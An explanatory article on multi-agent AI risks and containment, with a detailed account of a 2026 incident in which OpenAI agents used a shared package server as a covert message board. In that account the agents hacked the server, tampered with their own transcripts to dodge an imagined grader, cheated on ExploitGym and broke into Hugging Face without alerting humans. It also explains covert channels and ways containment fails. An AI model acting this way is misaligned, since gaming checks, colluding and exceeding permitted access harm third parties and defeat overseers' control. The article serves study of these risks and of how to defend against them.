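# Combining AI systems or keeping them apart: multi-agent risks and containment

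## What does it mean to combine AI systems or keep them apart?

Anyone who runs several capable AI systems has to decide which of them may exchange information, how they may do it, and who can watch the exchange. Research on multi-agent risks covers what happens when AI systems interact, by design or by accident. Research on containment is about how to limit what an AI system can reach, including people, networks and other AI systems. The two fields overlap because some failures appear only when systems interact, and the most direct way to prevent an interaction is to keep the systems apart. Separation also has a drawback, because AI systems that work together can divide up a large job or check one another's work.

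### Agents and instances

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are AI models that work in a loop. An agent plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result, and plans again. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard parts of an agent: a language model that does the reasoning, components that take in information and operate tools, and a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The difference from a chatbot matters for safety because a filter can catch a chatbot's harmful text before anyone reads it, but can't take back a payment an agent has made or restore a file it has deleted. The deletion also affects any other agent that later needs the file.

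An instance is one running copy of a model. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). One company may have thousands running at once to answer many customers, to check a large body of code for security flaws with a separate instance for each file, or to repeat a test enough times to get a reliable score. These instances have all had the same training, but they differ in their task, their tools and what they have read so far.

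Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system, whether or not anybody set out to build one.

### Three ways of putting systems together

In a designed team, the operator gives the agents an official channel. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists several commercial products that already worked this way in August 2025. Grok 4 Heavy put several agents to work on one task in parallel, and the programming assistant Claude Code handed parts of a job to subagents. A programmer who asks such an assistant to fix a bug may be using several agents without knowing it. The operator can in principle read both the instructions sent to the subagents and the results they return.

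Independent agents can also meet because they share machines or services. Suppose two colleagues each set a coding agent to work on the same company server, and neither tells their agent about the other. Each agent will see files change without knowing why. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Researchers told three instances to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. In the best-known incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work independently found one another through a shared package manager and attacked the company Hugging Face.

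AI systems with different owners can also interact on the open internet. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used pricing bots that reacted to each other's prices. Hammond and colleagues recount that both bots ended up pricing a biology textbook at $24 million. The bots were far simpler than today's agents, but the structure of the problem is the same. Neither seller could have found the fault by testing one bot on its own, and neither controlled the other's bot. A company can isolate its own agents from one another but can't do the same for everyone else's, which is one reason the subject involves governance as well as technical work.

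### Degrees of separation

Strict isolation means that one system can neither affect another nor learn from it. Most practical arrangements are less strict, and they differ in which channels they leave open. A channel is anything through which one system can pass information to another.

Two conversations with the same model on one machine are only weakly separated. The software keeps the text of one conversation out of the other, but both depend on the same hardware and operating system. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that adds a barrier around files and running programs. Sandboxes often still rely on a shared service, such as a server that supplies software packages, and information could pass between them through any service that stores what one user sends and shows it to another. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. An agent inside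 one should see nothing of its neighbours unless a network or a common service connects them.

AI systems that are kept apart are usually still connected by something, often on purpose, so the number of barriers between them is a poor guide to how separate they are. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, then a shared forum to coordinate a search for software flaws. Three agents with conflicting instructions for rewriting a program had separate virtual machines and no forum, but all of them could reach a fourth machine where the program ran, so each could affect the others through the program. In a simulated market, researchers removed every direct line of communication and left only a public board of listings, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny.

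An air gap is among the strongest forms of separation. The computers have no cable or wireless link to each other, so data crosses only when a person carries it. But if both computers run the same model, the two systems still share the same training. Hammond and colleagues note that the decisions of two systems can line up because of a common cause, with no message passing between them, and shared training is an obvious candidate.

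### Three failures and seven risk factors

Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers brought together by the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act compatibly. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which they described as pulling to the left. When paired, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two systems can each follow their own rules correctly and still block an emergency vehicle together.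 But the researchers deliberately created the conflict, so the results don't indicate how often such failures happen.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that is not on the Pareto frontier. In such an outcome, at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. War fits this definition because both sides could usually have had the same settlement without the destruction. An overfished lake fits it too. In GovSim, a set of simulated resource problems that includes a shared fishery, even the best language models prevented the resource from collapsing through overuse in only 54% of runs.

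Collusion is cooperation that the operators or the public do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and economists later found that margins had risen by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. The term also covers an AI monitor that cooperates with the AI it is supposed to monitor, which is a worry for any safety scheme that relies on one system to check another.

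Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models improve, because agents that share a goal mostly need to communicate and predict each other well. They don't expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, which stem from what the agents are trying to get. Greater skill may make those failures worse.

The seven risk factors are mechanisms that can lead to these failures. They overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not regard the list as complete. All the examples below are theirs.

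| Risk factor | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not. | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled others about the market. |
| Network effects | Small changes to the members or links of a network greatly change how the whole behaves. | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times in a row, and its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60%. |
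| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours unwanted traits. | When new generations of GPT-4 agents could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones, cooperation began at around 70% and declined. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. | The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in May 2010. Later studies found that trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it. |
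| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they use binding promises as threats. | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system guaranteed a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated, with little chance of calling it off. |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has. | A termite colony builds a mound that a single termite could not. |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new methods of attack and new targets. | After training on texts about manipulating language models, a model tried to hijack its AI grader in 4% of cases. It never tried this when told that a human would grade it. |

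The evidence behind the table is uneven. Termites and the Cold War are analogies, and the trading programs of 2010 were not agents in today's sense. Emergent agency was the only factor for which the researchers had no case study. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in February 2025, it acknowledged in *New Report* that most of these dynamics had not yet appeared. Eighteen months later, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the same foundation, Anderson counted three prominent incidents within a year in which the interaction of agents mattered, including the OpenAI one. He concluded that several of the threats foreseen in 2025 had now occurred.

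Some specialists doubt that multi-agent risk should be its own category. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". This disagreement is partly about classification. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system, but they include risks that become much harder to handle when there are several, so a catalyst would qualify. The objection is stronger as a warning about evidence, because when a group of agents does harm, the cause is not necessarily that there were several of them.

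### Why developers tested systems one at a time

Testing one system at a time made sense for a long while. Groups of advanced agents were rare, and most of them worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Researchers had not yet made even one system safe, and making several safe together could only be harder. They were also focused on malicious human users as the adversary. The practical obstacles to testing groups remain. Running many copies of a leading model is expensive, and a realistic environment for them is difficult to build. To test two companies' agents together, the companies would have to cooperate on matters they regard as commercially sensitive.

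The practice has been slow to change. Li and colleagues catalogue 40 agent safety benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 and find that most of the work is in constrained, sandboxed settings. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing what they tested. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in any of these cards: some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition.

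An experiment by Anthropic illustrates what such testing misses. The researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to push their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The harm came from many agents arriving at the same tactic at once. One agent doing this alone would probably have got its job done, and a tester might have noted only a minor fault.

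*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this problem the agent-system evaluation gap. Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail as a system. According to the report, such failures often need time to emerge and spread, so a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. It recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration they will have in use and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Official guidance has started to move in the same direction. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deployment.

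It is hard to tell from a test of the whole group what the interaction contributed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four cases. A failure may be just as bad without any interaction, become worse because of it, or appear only because of it. The fourth case covers security properties that exist only where agents act for several different people or organisations. To tell the first two cases apart, a tester has to try the same attack on a single agent and compare the results. The survey found 21 studies that had measured either effect.

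The comparison matters because an effect of having many agents can be mistaken for an effect of their interaction. Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of leaking a password, and none has any contact with the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An observer who saw only the group's record might blame the agents' influence on one another, but separating them further would not lower the figure.

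## Why keep AI systems apart?

Separating AI agents could limit what a leaked password exposes. Suppose a hundred agents each have an independent 1% chance of leaking their password. If they all share one password to a company's records, a single leak exposes everything, and the expected loss is 63% of the records. If each agent has its own password to a different hundredth of the records, the expected loss is 1%.

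This is the simplest of five safety arguments for isolation. They rest on different premises, and some call for much stricter separation than others. Most of the premises are factual and can be tested, but people's values determine how much inconvenience they should accept for a given amount of safety. Operators also have legal reasons to separate systems, such as being able to tell whose agent caused damage.

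### Limiting the damage from one fault

Sooner or later, some system will go wrong or fall under an attacker's control, and the operator can't predict which one. The harm it does depends on what it can reach, so isolation that limits what each system can reach also limits the harm any one of them can do. Shipbuilders divide hulls into watertight compartments for the same reason. This argument applies even if the AI systems don't cooperate or aren't intelligent.

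The assumption most likely to fail is that the barriers between systems will hold. An operator can test it by putting a hostile agent in one compartment and seeing how far it gets. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a research environment in which each run had its own container, but many runs shared a credential for the package server. Agents used that credential to gain administrator access to the server.

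### Stopping systems from pooling what they have

Some harmful tasks need several things at once, such as a software flaw, a working password and the location of a file. If a group of AI systems has all three but no single system does, and the systems would combine them if they could, cutting the communication channels between them keeps the group from carrying out the task.

Sharing findings could have a large effect. Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 10% chance of finding each of the three items. Any given agent finds all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the chance that at least one of a hundred isolated agents does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the agents share their findings, they only need to find all three items between them, and the chance of that is above 99.9%.

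This calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the searches are independent and that sharing takes no time or effort. It also gives the lone agent only a hundredth of the group's total search time. A fairer test would let one agent search for as long as all hundred combined. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) considered a similar comparison in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the OpenAI incident. They judged that the agents reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

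Pooling is hard to prevent with partial measures. A random twelve-character password contains fewer than 80 bits, so a channel carrying one bit a minute would deliver it in under 80 minutes.

### Keeping errors independent

Operators often use one AI system to check another. The check is worth having only if the two tend to make different mistakes. If each goes wrong with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), the chance that both go wrong together is

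p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they always err together, in which case the second system adds nothing. The argument for isolation is that contact makes their errors more correlated, because one system receives the other's answer and repeats it.

Contact can also make each system more accurate, which is one of the main reasons to combine systems. But if contact makes their errors more correlated, the systems can become worse at checking each other. For example, if discussion cuts two systems' error rates from 10% to 5% each but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5, the chance that both are wrong rises from 1% to about 2.6%. Researchers can measure both effects by giving systems the same questions with and without contact.

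Isolation alone is unlikely to bring the correlation down to zero when the two systems share their training.

### Stopping bad behaviour from spreading

If agents copy their neighbours, one agent that cheats on its task can lead many others to cheat. As in an epidemic, the spread depends on how many others each affected agent goes on to affect. An agent in contact with 20 others, each with a 10% chance of copying it, affects two on average, so the cheating can keep spreading. If the operator cuts each agent's contacts to eight, the average falls to 0.8 and the cheating dies out. Partial separation can therefore stop cheating from spreading, but a single narrow channel is enough for agents to combine their pieces of a password.

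Researchers can test whether agents copy one another by placing a misbehaving agent among well-behaved ones. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, notes that OpenAI counts agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the July incident. Bad behaviour could also spread through training, if a later model learns from records of an earlier model's misconduct, and barriers between running instances would not prevent this.

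### Making test results mean what they seem to mean

A test score is evidence of what one AI system can do only if the system got the score by its own work. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, found that agents had opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs. In 18 runs, agents had read files from a different run, and in 16 of those the files included a finished solution. The researchers then replaced the hidden material with placeholders and logged every attempt to read it. In 80% of these sealed runs, an agent still opened the decoy that stood in for the hidden test file. The study's main findings held up in the sealed runs, but the researchers could not have known that without doing them.

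Contact between copies of a system also distorts test statistics, because testers run many copies and treat the results as separate trials. If the results of n runs have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. A hundred runs with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent runs, and a tester who ignores the correlation will report a margin of error less than a third of its proper size.

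Isolation does nothing to close the agent-system evaluation gap, because an isolated test shows only what a system does alone.

### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers leave the customer with evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted to stop the program from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it.

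Leaks are hard to prevent because a program can pass on information in so many ways. It could write to a file that its owner can read, send a message, or hide a few bits in the bill for its services. A subtler method uses file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program already has open, so the leaking program can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, while an accomplice keeps trying to open the same file. With two more files to keep time, the pair can transmit a stream of bits without writing anything. The leaking program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and the accomplice can read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information.

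Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This would work, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His more permissive second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if that one is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak information or help with a leak. The remaining covert channels must be handled separately, for example by slowing the program down so that its use of the machine reveals nothing. This can be inefficient, so Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage limit the capacity of the channel instead.

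Of the founding texts, Lampson's 1973 "A Note on the Confinement Problem" comes closest to the problem of separating AI systems, although it is about ordinary programs. Its transitivity rule says that any untrusted program a confined program calls must also be confined. This rule covers exactly the weak point in OpenAI's environment, where many sandboxed agents could call a package server that was neither confined nor trustworthy. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which improvised their leak, Lampson's leaking program and its accomplice had an owner who planned it.

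### Boxing an AI

When people began to worry about superhuman AI, they mostly pictured one AI and its human keepers. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran the first AI-box experiments to answer people who thought that sealed hardware with a single text channel would be safe. He believed the weak point was the person at the other end of the channel. In each game, he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they chatted privately for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out, although the first would have received $10 and the second $20 for keeping him in the box.

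According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Yudkowsky played five such games and Justin Corwin played 26, with mixed results. Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's subjects came to him. The games are weak evidence about AI, partly because a human played the machine. The rules also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine the arguments that worked. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games do show that some people who were sure they could not be persuaded were wrong.

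The rules allowed one AI and one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky listed possible variants. Several add more gatekeepers, including a committee whose members the AI could approach in secret, but none adds a second AI.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered confining an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Their main concern, too, was the relation between the AI and its users. Two years later, in the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism would compare their answers and show them to a human only if they all agreed. This method relies on the oracles making independent errors, so it fails if they can arrange to give the same false answer. Eric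 Drexler, an engineer who has written widely on AI, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion among such question-answering systems is easy to avoid.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, brought the subject back to computer security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They imagined one that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* and whose only goal is a high score. It finds a bug in the game that lets it write its own score, then uses other bugs to run code on the server that hosts the game. From there it may discover the internet. The example anticipated the 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents also broke out while trying to pass a test.

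A container, in their sense, should let researchers test a system they don't fully understand and trust the results. They set six requirements for it:

- It blocks unintended channels, including any that would let information persist from one test to the next.
- It protects logs from tampering.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down.
- It makes runs reproducible.
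- It allows a complete reset of the hardware.
- It isolates tests, so that experiments running at the same time or on the same hardware cannot communicate with each other.

The last requirement is explicitly to keep AI systems apart, and Babcock and colleagues explain it in a single sentence. Elsewhere they give a reason to take it seriously. They expect that an AGI with goals would probably want similar AGIs to continue to exist, because those AGIs could pursue the same goals. They do not work out what this would mean for a building that houses many copies of one AGI.

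The later literature still focused on people. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a review of containment research, describes the purpose of containment as controlling interactions between an AGI and humans. Similarly, in practice, when OpenAI explains its controls, it names the risks of unauthorised outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model does on the network, but not communication between agents.

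### Does containment weaken as systems become more capable?

The standard objection is that containment works less well on more capable systems, which need it more, because they are better at finding security flaws and persuading people. Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-written *The AGI Containment Problem*, concluded four years later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI systems cannot be contained. He cites a general consensus among researchers, but his source is a remark in an earlier work, which is much weaker evidence than a survey. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

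Alfonseca and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program, one could build a second program that runs the first to its end and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when the first one finishes, so the procedure could also decide whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

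As Yampolskiy notes, the result holds only for arbitrary programs. It is a problem for a container that tries to let only safe actions through, because the container has to tell them from harmful ones. A sandbox with no network connection doesn't have to make that distinction, since it blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. Similarly, any operating system can cut a program off after an hour, even though nobody can decide in general whether a program will ever stop on its own.

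The practical evidence is more troubling. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done the same for years. He thought the models had changed, becoming strong enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The incident only partly supports the objection, though, because OpenAI's agents first exchanged notes in May through a server and a credential they all shared, without exploiting any flaw. Stricter isolation would have removed both, so the incident is weak evidence of how a well-built container would have held up.

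Separating AI systems from one another is in one respect harder than boxing a single AI, because a second AI may be trying to receive the first one's message, while a gatekeeper is trying not to be persuaded. The file-lock trick shows how little two programs need to communicate when both are looking for a channel.

The usual reply to the objection is that containment was never meant to work alone. Babcock and colleagues described testing as a complement to good design and wanted containers so that developers could study a system before trusting it. Bostrom likewise recommended limits on what an AI can do, but only as a supplement to work on its goals. OpenAI's plan after the incident combines containment with monitoring, alignment and incident response.

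Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers is heavy containment, since it would greatly limit both the AI's usefulness and the developers' ability to study it. The researchers thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that can improve themselves. No single mechanism seemed adequate to them, so they proposed overlapping layers, with detectors to catch an AI that had broken through one layer before it got through the next.

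The reply is right that containment is meant to supplement alignment, but it is less useful if it fails in the same cases. The formula for two checkers also applies to two safeguards. A well-aligned system rarely tests its container. The system that tests it hardest is both badly aligned and very capable, and the container is weakest against that system. Containment should therefore help most with systems that are dangerous but can't yet defeat it. It may still give people time to respond to stronger ones, provided somebody is watching. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19.

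## What happened when isolated agents at OpenAI found each other?

The OpenAI incident began in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Most of what is known about the OpenAI incident comes from two reports published on August 26. OpenAI wrote one, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the other with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. These three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read the agents' messages and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Claims about what the agents believed or wanted are based on those chains of thought.

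### The intended isolation

In both training and testing, each run's container gave the agent a command line and a way to install software. Separate controls determined what the agent could reach on the network. Some tasks allowed limited web browsing, while others were supposed to run without internet access.

Agents still needed software packages, which programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI ran its own package server, using a product called Artifactory, so that containers would never have to contact those sites directly. This was a reasonable security measure, since one internal server is easier to control than thousands of outside connections. But it also meant that otherwise separate agents shared a server, and many logged in with the same credential. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activities apart. Even before any agents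 had tried to communicate, an agent that looked around the server could see what others were installing.

### The first message board

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package server. It failed, but it left a file behind.

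On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file for its task but didn't have it. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might, so it left a note on the server asking anyone who had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started writing their own, which the shared credential already allowed.

By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server.

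OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents continued until their traffic overloaded the server, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a new server on July 6 without the old messages. It removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known flaws, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

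The June 27 responders had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that it existed or that communication between agents mattered. Without this information, the leaders chose a repair that fixed a security hole but left the agents sharing one server.

OpenAI had trained the model that later led the attack during the weeks when the first board was running. Wiping the server removed the messages, but it could not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

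### The second message board

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves the exploit worked. After July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

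By the afternoon of July 8, some agents were again exchanging messages through the server. That evening, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that most of the others would use. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed many other agents on the server. It could create folders there, so it put a request for ideas in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

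Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they held back because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent most of the next few days trying to get around one.

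As part of this effort, they tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small test alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

The work soon became somewhat organised. On the morning of July 9, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

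Agents also developed rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, using credentials from a machine the agents had compromised, and asked on the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The rules didn't always work well. In one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them.

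The group was less effective than these details make it look. By July 13 it still had no general way to beat the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found it hard to judge how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next day, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its production servers. They also took more credentials, private data and four private code repositories.

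About 700 agents took part in the attack. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on July 11, after one agent had confirmed that the first intrusion worked. The higher figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They were not representative of OpenAI's agents, since they had already joined a project to cheat on the test, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. Some of the 533 may also have taken part only briefly. The figure is good evidence of how quickly an established group can change direction, but much weaker evidence of what an agent that had never met the group would do. However, agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined in quickly.

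To learn why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 that did so during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had directly assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

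Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. The mention of peers suggests imitation, but the agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, so many could have reached the same conclusion separately. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a controlled experiment.

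The attack lost momentum for reasons that remain unclear. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

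On July 19, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, used them to regain administrator rights and gained access to more of OpenAI's internal systems. This activity set off an alert the same day. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had been using on another company's storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The later agents could use the keys without running at the same time as the agents that left them. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had asked for containers in which no information could persist from one test to the next, and this incident is an example of what can happen without them.

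### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grading works. The board let agents get around this by leaving a small program running that would report to the board when the grading began. The agent gained nothing from the report, and it risked losing its score if a mistake interrupted the grading. Several agents did it anyway, and one described the plan in its reasoning as altruistic.

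Other experiments carried more risk. Some agents agreed to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version that the group had prepared. If the system did not, they would almost certainly fail. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One volunteer tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent replied that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether it did.

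In an earlier case, an agent volunteered for a test that could crash its machine irrecoverably. It said it would report back but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were telling the rest of the board not to repeat the test.

Some of these sacrifices were smaller than they look. Agents that had seen their flag by an improper route believed that the imagined grader would disqualify them whatever they did next, which they called being poisoned. One poisoned agent, which had a very large budget left, called its sacrifice "rational" because it had little to lose. Agents may also have treated messages from the board as instructions. They did not always put the group first. The agent that invented the reporting programs deleted its own minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

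Neither explanation fully accounts for the agents' behavior. Agents routinely gave away discoveries that were irrelevant to their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades, and they did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

In deciding whether to keep agents apart, the volunteers' motive matters less than what the group learned. One volunteer's program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to plan further experiments. A lone agent could not have learned it this way, however long it ran, because it would have had to finish its task to find out. Communication let some agents finish their tasks so that others could learn from the results, which isolation would prevent.

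### What caused it

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It says the agents readily sent such messages because they had been trained with an official collaboration tool.

The evidence is strongest for the tasks. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, despite many attempts. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. An agent with such a task has good reason to look for another route. The package server is a likely place to look, because ExploitGym's tasks involve existing software and agents often try to download other versions of it.

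OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, so its agents searched for longer. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board, probably partly because an agent that runs for days has more chances to find a message board than one that stops after an hour. But training had also rewarded agents for going outside the limits of a task. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that cheating had become more common as the runs went on. In at least one run, agents had also probed systems outside the task more often over time.

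The explanation based on the collaboration tool is less certain. OpenAI trains its leading models to start subagents and exchange information with them through this tool, and it rewards this teamwork. OpenAI believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents wrote notes into a shared system, often as a memory aid. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to collaborate, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

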